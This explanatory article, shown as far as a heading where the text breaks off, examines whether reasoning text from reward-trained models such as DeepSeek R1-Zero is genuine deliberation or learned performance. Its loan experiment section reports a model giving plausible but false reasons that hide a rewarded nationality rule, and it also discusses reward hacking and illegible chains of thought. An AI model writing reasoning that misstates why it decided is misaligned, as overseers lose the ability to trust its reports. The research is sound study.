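# Is reasoning learned from reward on final answers the model's own deliberation or a learned performance?

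## How reward on final answers produces reasoning text

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out working before it gives its answer. The working often reads like a person thinking on paper. It sets up the problem, tries something, breaks off with "wait", goes back over a line of algebra, and occasionally contains an "aha moment". OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first model of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published enough about its training for outsiders to debate what the working is.

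Developers train some models by grading only the final answer, without giving them worked examples to copy, yet after enough training the models' reasoning text includes checks and changes of mind. One reading is that the model has learned to deliberate because deliberating leads to correct answers. Another is that "wait" and similar phrases happened to appear in responses that scored well, and training kept them for that reason. A third position rejects both readings, holding that the text has no author who could be deliberating.

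The cleanest public case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first described it. Eight months later, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, added the training details and a long supplement. The preprint states that behaviours such as reflection "arise spontaneously", while the *Nature* version states that they "seemed to emerge organically". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team cut back its anthropomorphic descriptions after comments from the referees.

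### From a base model to R1-Zero

Training starts with a base model, a network that has so far been trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, a worked solution, or more questions from the same exam, since web pages contain all of these. DeepSeek's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek's researchers write in the supplement that they did not deliberately include synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They also write that, because the data contained so much mathematics and code, the model's training had included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data".

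A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. The base model could already write plausible traces with occasional second thoughts, so it is unclear whether reward created the habit of revising or selected it from patterns the model had learned from human text.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying only outcome-based reinforcement learning to this base model. This kind of training samples whole responses, scores only the final answer (and sometimes the format), and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually did supervised fine-tuning first, in which the model learns to copy good responses, but DeepSeek deliberately skipped that stage. Guo and colleagues explain this choice with the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns may limit what the model explores. They add in the supplement that the solutions people write tend to omit explicit reflection and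 verification.

Each question went into the same short template, which sets up a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Before answering, the assistant is to go through "the reasoning process in the mind", with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The template does not tell the model to check its work or try a second method. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers avoided "mandating reflective reasoning or promoting particular problem-solving strategies" so that they could see what developed without them. The template is not quite neutral, though, because it asks for a reasoning process in a mind before an answer, and a model trained on web text has seen plenty of writing that fits that description.

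Each response then earns an accuracy reward if its final answer is right. For math problems, the model has to put the answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For programming problems, another program runs the code against test cases. The science questions are multiple choice. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training set because it had no reliable way to grade them. A separate format reward, weighted equally, goes to responses that keep their reasoning inside the designated tags.

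A response can contain anything inside the tags. A clean derivation, a lucky recovery from a false start and a page of irrelevant text all score the same if the last line is the same. DeepSeek tried grading the steps with a process reward model, a second network that scores intermediate steps, but lists this among its failed attempts. It is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is correct. Using a network as the grader also invites reward hacking, where the model being trained finds ways to raise its score that have nothing to do with the task.

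*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model for mathematical proofs whose training gives it an incentive to find and fix faults in its own reasoning before it finishes. This training rewards checking directly, which R1-Zero's training did not.

### What appeared in the traces

Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million scored responses. Guo and colleagues tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the preprint). Human competitors average 37.8%, according to the supplement.

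The responses also grew longer, into the hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but their own methods section makes that hard to accept as it stands. DeepSeek raised its cap on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and the same researchers credit the change with a substantial jump in both length and score. The choice of algorithm may also have helped, because DeepSeek's version does not add up a small penalty at every token, as the common alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually does. That total penalty grows with the length of the response.

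The model also used more words that suggest reflection. Three people chose ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "check", "however" and "but", and their count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

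That may be right, but the evidence is weak. It consists of word counts, and longer responses contain more of almost every word. "But" and "however" appear in any argument, reflective or not. The surge in "wait" also came very close to the point where DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the higher limit may have contributed as much as a new stage of development.

The best-known trace comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find, for $a > 1$, the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again, and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. After an omission that DeepSeek marks with dots, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It proposes going through the problem again step by step, returns to the original equation, and squares both sides. The excerpt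 ends as it is about to square a second time. DeepSeek's caption reads, "The model learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone."

The quartic is correct, but squaring has introduced roots that do not solve the original equation. The quartic has no $x^3$ term, so its four roots add up to zero, which is the wrong answer. Read as a quadratic in $a$, it factors into $(a - x^2 - x - 1)(a - x^2 + x) = 0$. Only the left-hand factor yields a genuine solution, and the sum is $(\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1)/2$. Rechecking was therefore a good idea at this point. But the lines that DeepSeek published after the "aha" repeat the earlier steps without mentioning false roots, and they stop before reaching an answer, so the excerpt is weak evidence that the model had noticed the problem.

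### The released R1 had different training

Most people who have read a DeepSeek reasoning trace have read one from R1, whose traces have a more complicated origin. R1-Zero wrote text that was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-response. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in several stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand prepared reasoning examples, the "cold-start" data.

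*DeepSeek-R1* is vague about where those examples came from, listing several approaches that the team explored, such as prompting models directly for "detailed answers with reflection and verification". According to the supplement, DeepSeek sampled several traces from R1-Zero for each of several thousand problems and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Human annotators then rewrote some of these traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model restyled the rest, using the rewritten traces as examples in its prompt, and people checked the results a second time. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, polished the wording and translated each trace into the language of its question.

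The researchers also say they preferred traces that first make sense of the problem and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification, all in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, though its most famous sentence uses "I". R1 writes "I" much more often. The first-person style was "primarily product-driven", since users find it more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The researchers write that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

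R1's reasoning text is weak evidence of what reward alone produces, because a phrase like "I should double-check this" may come from the base model's pretraining data, from reward, from an annotator, or from a language model imitating an annotator.

Later stages of R1's training make the origin of its reasoning text even harder to trace. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model with an extra reward for language consistency, the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. It then collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model, filtered out those with mixed languages or long paragraphs, added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, and fine-tuned again. In the last stage, a safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary. Parts of R1's training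 therefore scored the reasoning text directly, but only for its language and safety.

The human style came with some loss of mathematical accuracy. The first checkpoint after the cold start scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, a drop Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the cold-start set. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 79.8% in the finished R1. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad from the same year, R1-Zero still scored higher, with 88.1% against R1's 78.8%.

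### How the update reaches the words in the middle

A score on the last line changes the words before it because the update treats a response as a single object. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, given the question and everything written so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. Training by policy gradient, the family of methods that DeepSeek used, takes a batch of sampled responses and adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with better-than-average scores become more probable and the others less so. DeepSeek's variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the average over the group of responses to the same question. Leaving aside two safeguards that keep each update small, the rule is

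$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\!\left(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $q$ is the question, $G$ is the number of responses to it, $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of response $i$, and $r_i$ is that response's reward. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely at that position. The advantage $A_i$ is how far the response's reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.

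$A_i$ is outside the inner sum, so every token of a response is weighted by the same value, whatever it contributed. PPO would use another network to estimate how well a response is going partway through, but GRPO has no such estimate. According to the supplement, these estimates are especially poor for long reasoning, because later text may contradict earlier text.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that tangents and dead ends earn the same reward as productive steps if the final answer is right. He thinks it is "strange" to train a system only on outcomes and then believe it has learned something about process.

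To illustrate the objection, suppose the model writes eight traces for one problem, and four of them contain the phrase "wait, let me check". Three of those four end in the correct answer, as does one of the other four. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If all eight traces use the tags properly, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the mean removes it. The mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards are both 0.5, so each correct trace has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

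| Traces | Correct (+1 each) | Wrong (−1 each) | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with "wait, let me check" | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Four without it | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes the phrase more likely whether the three successful checks each caught a slip, went over lines that were already right and found nothing, or came after the model had in effect settled on its answer. The eight rewards are the same in every case, so the update is too.

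One group of eight traces is little evidence either way. If the phrase has no effect and four of the eight traces were going to be right regardless, chance alone puts three or more of those four among the "wait" traces in 17 of 70 possible arrangements, or about 24%. It puts three or more among the other traces equally often. Over many thousands of questions, the resulting chance increases and decreases in the phrase's probability roughly cancel. Because the model samples each token at random given the text so far, a phrase that never changes how a response ends should gain nothing on average. Kambhampati's objection is therefore too strong if it means that reward on outcomes can carry no information about process. Over many samples, reward does provide information about whether a phrase makes a difference, but not about how. Training would reinforce a "wait" that helped only by making the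 response longer, just as it would reinforce one that helped the model find mistakes.

The averaging also has a limit, because the same parameters produce the phrase in thousands of different places. If writing "wait" before a shaky line of algebra raises reward, the update that encourages it there will probably encourage it before sound lines too, where it does nothing. And a phrase that helped early in training may persist after it stops helping.

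The example depends on the model being right some of the time. If all eight answers had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question about getting answers right. Kambhampati also argues that the method works only if the base model is already a decent guesser. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. Its early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they fell into repetition as their responses grew longer. The gains came with models of 32 billion parameters and more.

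### Two working definitions

"The model's own deliberation" and "a learned performance" are too loose to test, so this reference uses its own working definitions. Authored deliberation is reasoning whose steps affect the answer, respond to what the model registers about the problem, and persist because they help to get things right. Learned performance is reasoning-like text whose form comes from its past association with reward, not from helping to reach the answer.

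Authored deliberation thus has three marks, and each is open to evidence.

- **The step affects the answer.** Delete the "wait" and the check that follows it, or alter what the check finds, and the answer should sometimes change. In the example above, the test is whether any of the three successful traces would have ended wrong without its check.
- **The step responds to something the model registers.** A revision should tend to come where the model's internal state reflects trouble, such as low confidence in the line it has just written, and should be rarer where it does not. "Registers" has a thin meaning here: some difference inside the network that tracks how the problem is going, with no claim about awareness.
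- **The step persists because it helps.** This mark concerns history. Reward strengthens whatever goes along with right answers, and going along with right answers is weaker than helping to produce them, even if the two mostly converge over a long run of training.

A trace can have some of these marks and lack others. A model that wrote "wait, let me check" after every fifth line, whether or not there was any sign of trouble, would still catch some errors. Its checks would affect answers and would persist because they help, but they would not be responses to anything in the reasoning.

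## The view that the reasoning is the model's own deliberation

The people who train these models come closest to holding this view, though they are describing training and make no claim about deliberation in the philosophical sense. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero "naturally developed" its reasoning behaviours, a process it calls "self-evolution". According to the paper, the researchers only had to "provide it with the right incentives", and the model then "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

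Zhang, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, report something similar from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They started from a much smaller base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and used R1-Zero's template with a similar reward that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format, and deducted 0.1 for mixing languages. They were surprised that the model reflected, corrected itself and backtracked more often as training went on. They conclude that it develops a "self-verification" ability and describe reflection as "an adaptive behavior exhibited by the model during policy optimization".

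The words "naturally" and "autonomously" fairly describe the fact that nobody gave the model examples of checking to copy during this training, but they don't tell us what a check does once the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues infer an ability to verify from a keyword count, which has the same weakness as DeepSeek's. Their list includes "but" and "maybe", and one match is enough to label a response an "aha response". "Adaptive" implies that reflection spread because it served the objective, which a word count cannot establish.

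DeepSeek's own descriptions also give the view mixed support. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero explores reasoning patterns "independent of human priors", but they also write that the base model could already generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can "identify and optimize" the good ones. In the second description, the model supplies the candidates and the training algorithm selects among them. The view therefore needs an argument that does not rely on the developers' wording.

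### The argument from unspecified method

The argument runs as follows.

1. The reward depended on the final answer and the format. Training therefore set a goal and left the method open.
2. The model wrote checks although nobody told it to, and it wrote more of them as training continued.
3. A check, once written, is part of the input for everything the model writes after it.
4. Choosing means to an end in the light of one's own intermediate results is what deliberation is.
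5. So a model that checks its work in this way is deliberating, and the deliberation is its own, because nobody else supplied it.

The best support for the claims about method comes from another part of the Kuaishou work, where the researchers kept the same reward scheme but varied the training problems. A model trained only on mathematics rechecked its steps, and it also tried to reason step by step when given a coding task. A model trained only on code mostly went straight to the program, and in one published example it left the space between the reasoning tags empty. Checking appeared in long derivations, where one mistake makes the answer wrong, and hardly at all where a program could be written in one go. This is roughly what we would expect if the method depends on the task.

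Two things complicate this view. Zhang and colleagues put mathematics first in their final training recipe to encourage "reflective pauses" and "backtracking behaviors", so although the reward left the method open, the people choosing the problems had one in mind. Also, a model trained on mathematics and then on code scored 38.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while a model trained on a mixture from the start scored 35.1 and tended to answer coding questions with little planning. If longer reasoning accounts for the difference, the mixed-training model missed a method that would have helped it, which is awkward for the idea that the model finds the best means available.

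### A worked trace

The equation from R1-Zero's "aha moment" makes a good example if $a$ is 3. The following trace is invented. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{3 + x}} = x$. The model squares twice and gets

$$x^4 - 6x^2 - x + 6 = 0.$$

As before, the quartic's four roots add up to zero, and the model writes that the sum is 0 without checking for false roots.

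The model then writes "wait, let me substitute the roots back in". It factors the quartic as $(x - 1)(x + 2)(x^2 - x - 3) = 0$ and tries $x = 1$. The left side of the original equation is $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{4}} = 1$, which equals $x$. At $x = -2$ the left side is $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{1}} = \sqrt{2}$, which is not −2. The model concludes that squaring introduced false roots. It discards the other negative root, since a square root cannot be negative. It then tests the remaining root, about 2.3, and finds that the left side is about 0.8. Only $x = 1$ satisfies the equation, so the model changes its answer to 1.

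Any trace that ended in 1 would earn the same reward, so the model added the substitution on its own. The probability of every later token depends on the text before it ($o_{i,<t}$ in the update rule above), which now includes the failure at −2. If −2 had passed, the model would have had less reason to doubt its sum. What it does next depends on a result it produced itself, and on this view that dependence is deliberation.

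By contrast, a model might write "wait", square both sides again, get the same quartic and answer 0. This has the form of a revision, but nothing in it could have changed the model's course. The published part of the R1-Zero trace looks more like this.

The worked trace doesn't show that the written steps influenced the answer, because a model can have access to text without using it. The network might have computed the answer, 1, before it wrote the substitution. Only an experiment that changes the written steps can rule that out.

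### Deliberation as a mental action

The fourth step of the argument is a claim about what deliberation is, and philosophers have more demanding accounts. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend one in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012) and in their book *In Praise of Desire*. Arpaly (2015) writes in *Featured Philosop-her* that deliberation is an action, "sometimes done rationally and sometimes not", and that people mostly act for reasons without it. CASBS's *In praise of desire*, a summary of the book from a Stanford research centre, describes reason as the ability to perform mental actions that "help us to become settled about what to think or do".

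People do not usually decide to deliberate, so even if a model produces the word "wait" only because it is the next likely token, without deciding to check its work, it could still be deliberating. Koi's *Review of In Praise of Desire* explains that Arpaly and Schroeder treat deliberating as something a person can choose to do, and conclude that the abilities underlying agency must themselves be nondeliberative and nonvoluntary. Otherwise every act of deliberation would need an earlier one to start it, without end. Richard Holton, in a review also titled *In Praise of Desire*, finds this regress argument "somewhat inconclusive", since an opponent has several ways out. The view about models needs only a modest part of the argument, which is that deliberation can begin without a prior decision to deliberate.

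The account also allows for bad deliberation. A model that checks the same correct step four times may be deliberating poorly, as people do. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke responds to critics who fault models for relying on templates, adding irrelevant details, and overthinking easy problems. He argues that humans do the same, and that the critics' "principled reasoner" does not exist.

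A reasoning trace plausibly meets some of Arpaly and Schroeder's conditions. It is directed at an open question and ends by settling it, and the substitution in the worked trace helps to settle it correctly. It is less clear that writing the check is an action. *Practical Deliberation Is Normative* cites Arpaly and Schroeder, among others, for a common definition of deliberation as "a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind". A model sometimes checks and sometimes does not, but this is no evidence of voluntary control, because the model samples its tokens at random. A trace also provides no good evidence that the process is conscious. The working definition of authored deliberation used here requires neither consciousness nor voluntary control, so a model could meet it without meeting the common definition.

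Desire is the hardest condition to meet. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desires motivate deliberation, and they identify a person's intrinsic desires (for things wanted for their own sake) with states of the brain's reward system. Training a model by reward is only loosely parallel. A person's reward system is part of the person and keeps working while they think, whereas R1-Zero's reward came from a program outside the network that compared answers during training and is not used when the finished model answers a question.

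Training may have left something inside the network that functions as a desire for correct answers. A tendency to check its work in writing would not be enough. Arpaly argues that desires cause dispositions to act, but that habit causes some of these dispositions too. Someone who accepts her account and wants to credit the model with deliberation would have to show that its checking comes from more than habit.

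### What the view predicts

If the model checks its work to reach a correct answer, it should do so where checking is likely to help. It should therefore revise more often after steps it is unsure of than after routine ones.

The reward alone gives little reason to expect revisions to cluster where the model is uncertain. In DeepSeek's training, an unnecessary check did not lower the reward unless it pushed the response past the length limit. Zhang and colleagues set the advantage of any response over 10,000 tokens to zero, so their update did not make even those responses less likely. If revisions do cluster, that is evidence that they depend on something the model represents about the problem. Testing for this clustering requires a measure of uncertainty that does not rely on the model's words, such as a probe, a classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer from its internal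 activations.

The view also predicts that removing revisions will reduce accuracy on hard problems but have little effect on easy ones. The training update gives some independent support for this, since the model learns nothing from a question when all its responses earn the same reward. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of their groups of responses had identical rewards, typically because the model kept getting easy questions right. Any pressure towards checking must have come from the other questions, where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

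One could test this view on the worked trace by cutting it off just before "wait" and making the model answer at once. If the view is right, the model should answer 0. A fair test across many problems would also replace the deleted checks with filler of the same length, because extra text might help whatever it contains. If removing the checks barely changed accuracy on hard problems, that would be strong evidence against the view. The same result on easy problems would not count against it, since a model that answers directly can be right without deliberating, much as Arpaly thinks people usually are.

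### Producing a means and choosing it

The weakest step in the argument is from producing a means to choosing one. During training, R1-Zero wrote each response to a question without access to its other responses. If anything compared the responses and selected one, it was the training algorithm. Similarly, the immune system produces many different antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply. The body ends up with a means that suits its end, but nobody would say it deliberated about the antibodies' shape.

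The best reply is to give up the claim that the model chose its methods during training and to look for the choice inside a single trace. When the model has just written that the sum is 0, it could give that answer, square both sides again, or substitute the roots. Training explains why it is likely to substitute. But the model then applies the method to these roots, finds that −2 fails, and drops the answer it had. On this reply, the model only needs to have used its methods in a way that fits the problem, even if it did not choose them. This concession is reasonable on Arpaly and Schroeder's account, in which human deliberation also rests on capacities that nobody chose.

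The reply sets a low standard, since even a thermostat responds to intermediate results. Goedecke suggests a higher one when he separates reasoning from computation. He argues that shifting each letter of a string one place along the alphabet is computation, because a system that only does this cannot notice that it has gone wrong and try something else. For him, reasoning requires choosing between several options, which is why he calls "Wait" the most important token in these models. Unlike a thermostat, the worked trace meets this standard.

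Goedecke also mentions that anyone can make a reasoning model think for longer by adding "Wait" to its text. This is good evidence that the word affects what follows, but it is also a problem for the view, because the model will reconsider even when someone else added the word and nothing in its own work had gone wrong. The reply therefore covers only revisions that the model starts itself, and only if it tends to start them in the right places.

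## The view that the reasoning is a performance learned for reward

The rival view is that a model writes out checks and reconsiderations because such text was correlated with reward during training. This could be true even if the checks had no effect on the model's answers.

The view that the reasoning is a performance requires only that training kept a passage because it was correlated with reward. The word "performance" suggests an actor with an audience in mind, but the view doesn't require one. The claim that the model writes the passage in order to get reward goes further, since it would require something inside the network that represents reward and aims at it. Similarly, blind cave fish have remnants of eyes because their ancestors needed eyes, and this explanation doesn't require the fish to have any purpose.

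Two arguments for the view differ on whether the reasoning text helps the model. Caleb Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the text does nothing for the trained model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, accept that the text improves answers but doubt that it does so through its meaning.

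### How useless text could survive training

Biddulph used to expect that training on reward would make traces efficient, with every token useful. He gave up the idea because the update is cruder than he had assumed and strengthens the whole of a good response, not only the useful parts. He compares the process to evolution, which wired the retina backwards and left animals with organs they no longer use. He uses the term "vestigial reasoning" for patterns in a trace that were correlated with high reward during training but serve no purpose for the model.

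Reasoning text that doesn't help the model reach its answer could have arisen in two ways. It may have helped earlier in training, or it may never have helped and been reinforced because it happened to appear with correct answers. The second explanation is less plausible on a large scale, because chance associations roughly cancel out. Biddulph describes the first as a race between two ways of reaching an answer. The model can write out the relevant facts and use them, or it can compute the answer in a single forward pass, the one run of the network that produces a token. Writing may work better at first, but once the direct route works equally well, writing earns no extra reward, so nothing pushes the model to rely on it.

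Nothing pushes the model to drop the idle text either. Once a model has mastered its task, it earns the same reward almost every time and learns almost nothing more, so its mixture of useful and idle text tends to stay the same.

### The loan experiment

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up that Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) call preliminary. They trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge invented loan applications. Each application gives the person's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses, and asks for $5,000. In the prompt, the model is a loan officer whose main goal is to judge whether the applicant will repay. The model writes an analysis and then recommends "approve" or "reject".

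The reward followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, while a valid answer and the right format each earned up to half a point. The reward did not score the content of the analysis.

Biddulph explains how such training produces misleading text. At the start, the model approves some Canadians' loan applications by chance, perhaps without nationality playing any part in the decision. Those responses score well, and the update strengthens each whole response, including whatever reasons the model gave, such as a steady job or a small loan. Over many applications, only the link between "Canadian" and "approve" is reliably rewarded, so the model learns it. Responses that openly gave nationality as the reason were rare, and they would have scored the same as responses with the right answer and a different reason. Arditi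 and colleagues remark that training can hardly reinforce a pattern that never appears.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. It followed the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications and never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in an opening summary of the applicant.

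In one comparison, Arditi and colleagues gave the trained model the same application twice and changed only the nationality. The applicant was a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 and spent $64,355. The model approved the Canadian, with reasoning that described the gap as no major concern. It rejected the American, with reasoning that cited a relatively high risk of default. The reasoning for the American also gave the gap as $1,190 instead of $1,090, an error the reward did not penalize.

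### A rule that the reasoning gets wrong

Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other hidden rules. The most revealing pair concerns net income, which is income minus expenses. One rule is "Approve if net income is positive", which a loan officer might follow anyway. A model that reasons in the ordinary way gets the right answer under this rule, so reward strengthens reasoning that states the rule.

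The rule "Approve if net income is negative" reverses this. It rejects an applicant with a $90 surplus. If the model reasons that the applicant can cover the bills, it will probably approve and score badly. It scores better if it calls the surplus too thin, or ignores it and cites the applicant's age as a concern. The rule also approves an applicant with a $940 deficit, whom ordinary reasoning would reject. Here the model scores well if it calls the deficit minor and emphasizes the applicant's master's degree. In both cases, the rewarded responses play down what the figures show. Reward can only strengthen what the model writes, and the model is very unlikely to write the actual rule, "this person is losing money, so approve".

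The trained model's traces look like this. In one, a surplus of $90 leaves "very little room for additional debt". In another, a deficit of $940 is "not significant, which is a positive sign". Either passage could pass as a loan officer's note, and the absurdity shows only when a reader compares them. Arditi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each trace relied on the attribute in the hidden rule. They gave it one trace at a time, and it counted passages like these as openly using net income, so their figures probably overstate how accurately the traces reflect the model's reasoning.

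For each rule, they also measured how often the model answered correctly before training when its reasoning used the relevant attribute. After training, the model used the attribute more where its use had gone along with right answers, and less where it had gone along with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and all of them come from one model. Similarly, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models that learned through reward to solve an unfamiliar grid game while reasoning incoherently about its rules.

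Biddulph's conclusion that the misleading passages "do not help the model" is too hasty for the early part of training. Once the model has written that a deficit is minor, "approve" becomes a more natural thing to write next, so the passage may well have helped produce the answer that earned the reward. Whether the trained model still needs the passage is a separate question, and Biddulph proposed a test for it.

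### Making the model answer without reasoning

He predicted that the trained model would give much the same recommendations if it had to answer at once. Arditi tested this on the nationality rule by forcing each response to begin with the recommendation, using both the original prompt, which still asked for an analysis, and a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. In a reverse test, also in the write-up, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, left the trace as it was, and had the model recommend again. Arditi reported two variations in a reply to comments on the write-up.

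| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Write its analysis, then recommend | 99.5% follow the hidden rule |
| Recommend at once, original prompt | 73.6% follow the hidden rule |
| Recommend at once, prompt asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% follow the hidden rule |
| Recommend after its old trace, with the nationality swapped | about 85% keep the old recommendation |
| The same, but free to add to the trace | 75% keep the old recommendation |
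| The same, with only the first half of the trace | about 37% keep the old recommendation |

Biddulph takes the forced answers as evidence that the reasoning is vestigial. He attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had never had to answer first. That may explain part of the loss, but the loss is large. Half the applicants are Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%. If the model could either determine the right answer or only guess, scores of 81.3% and 73.6% mean that it could determine the answer for about 63% and 47% of applicants. The model can often answer correctly without its trace, but these figures do not show that it never needs one.

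The results with swapped applications are harder to reconcile with calling the reasoning "vestigial". When the trace pointed one way and the application the other, the recommendation usually followed the trace. This meets the definition of causal use, because a different trace would have led to a different answer. One commenter suggested that the model may still decide in advance. It would settle on a recommendation from the nationality, write excuses for it, and then take its answer from the excuses, which are easier to use than one word far back in the prompt. Arditi agreed that the model uses its traces as "reliable caches". The commenter expects this reliance to fade with longer or more varied training, though nobody in the exchange had tested that.

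The variations suggest that the model can also recover. When it had room to write more, it sometimes reversed its decision. In one case, just after calling an applicant's finances precarious, it added a sentence about the relatively high income and switched from rejecting to accepting.

The loan experiment therefore gives strong evidence that reward can produce a false account of the model's reasons, but weaker evidence that the account has no effect on the answer. The traces do affect the answer, and they respond to the nationality, which the model registers. These are two of the three marks of authored deliberation, but the stated reasons have no connection to the reason for the decision.

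Biddulph later proposed a cleaner test in a comment on Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Researchers would remove the suspect passages from a model's traces, or replace them with dots, and then fine-tune the model on the edited traces and its original answers so that it got used to working without those passages. If its accuracy recovered, the passages had carried nothing the model needed to reach its answers.

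### Length penalties and harder problems

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubts that vestigial reasoning would appear when reward depends only on outcomes, test questions resemble those in training, and there is a strong penalty for length. The commenter argues that the clearest examples fail one of the first two conditions. In one example, a model invents reasons for an answer that had leaked into its prompt. The commenter considers this situation unfamiliar to the model, but Biddulph thought the model had trained in the same setting. In another example, the training also scored what the model wrote.

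This objection mostly does not apply to the loan traces, because their reward covered only the answer and the format, and the new applications came from the same generator as the training ones. It does apply to the forced answers, because the model had always written its analysis first during training.

Biddulph concedes that a length penalty would probably remove useless text. He expects that with a penalty, the model in the loan task would end up writing no reasoning at all. He still advises against such penalties because they might teach a model to compress its reasoning into text that people cannot read.

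This concession limits the view without refuting it. R1-Zero's training had no length penalty, so its traces could contain a lot of text that did not help produce the answer, and if a penalty can remove text without reducing accuracy, that text was not needed. But the concession also means that how much of a trace is performance depends on how developers set up the training, and that reward on final answers does not make performance inevitable.

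Another commenter raised a problem that matters more for mathematics. A 20-line proof probably does not fit into one forward pass, so the model cannot already have the answer while it writes. Biddulph replied that some of the text could still be idle, because a model might be able to do five lines of the proof in a single pass and still write all 20.

That reply is consistent with some of the text helping to produce the answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task chosen to show clearly why steps are needed. The model receives the links of two separate chains, say A→B→C→D and W→X→Y→Z, in scrambled order, along with a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains it. Reward depends only on the final token. The model can't reach the answer in a single step, but if the starting point is A, it can get there by writing B, C and D in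 turn. According to the paper's full title, reward on outcomes leads to reasoning "only with the right data". At the opposite extreme, the loan task does not require reasoning to reach the correct answer, as Arditi accepted.

Jose looked for useless text in models that had trained on harder material. He found that several reasoning models, including R1, drift into garbled passages partway through their traces and then write a readable answer. When he cut the traces of QwQ, one of these models, at the point where they became illegible and forced it to answer immediately, its wrong answers rose by 36%. He concluded that the garbled parts were useful. A commenter objected that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later, which could account for the whole increase. Jose also sampled 100 responses to each question and found almost no relation between how readable a trace was and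 whether its answer was right. That fits the idea that garbled text is a by-product of reward, but it does not show that the text is useless.

### Text that helps without meaning what it appears to mean

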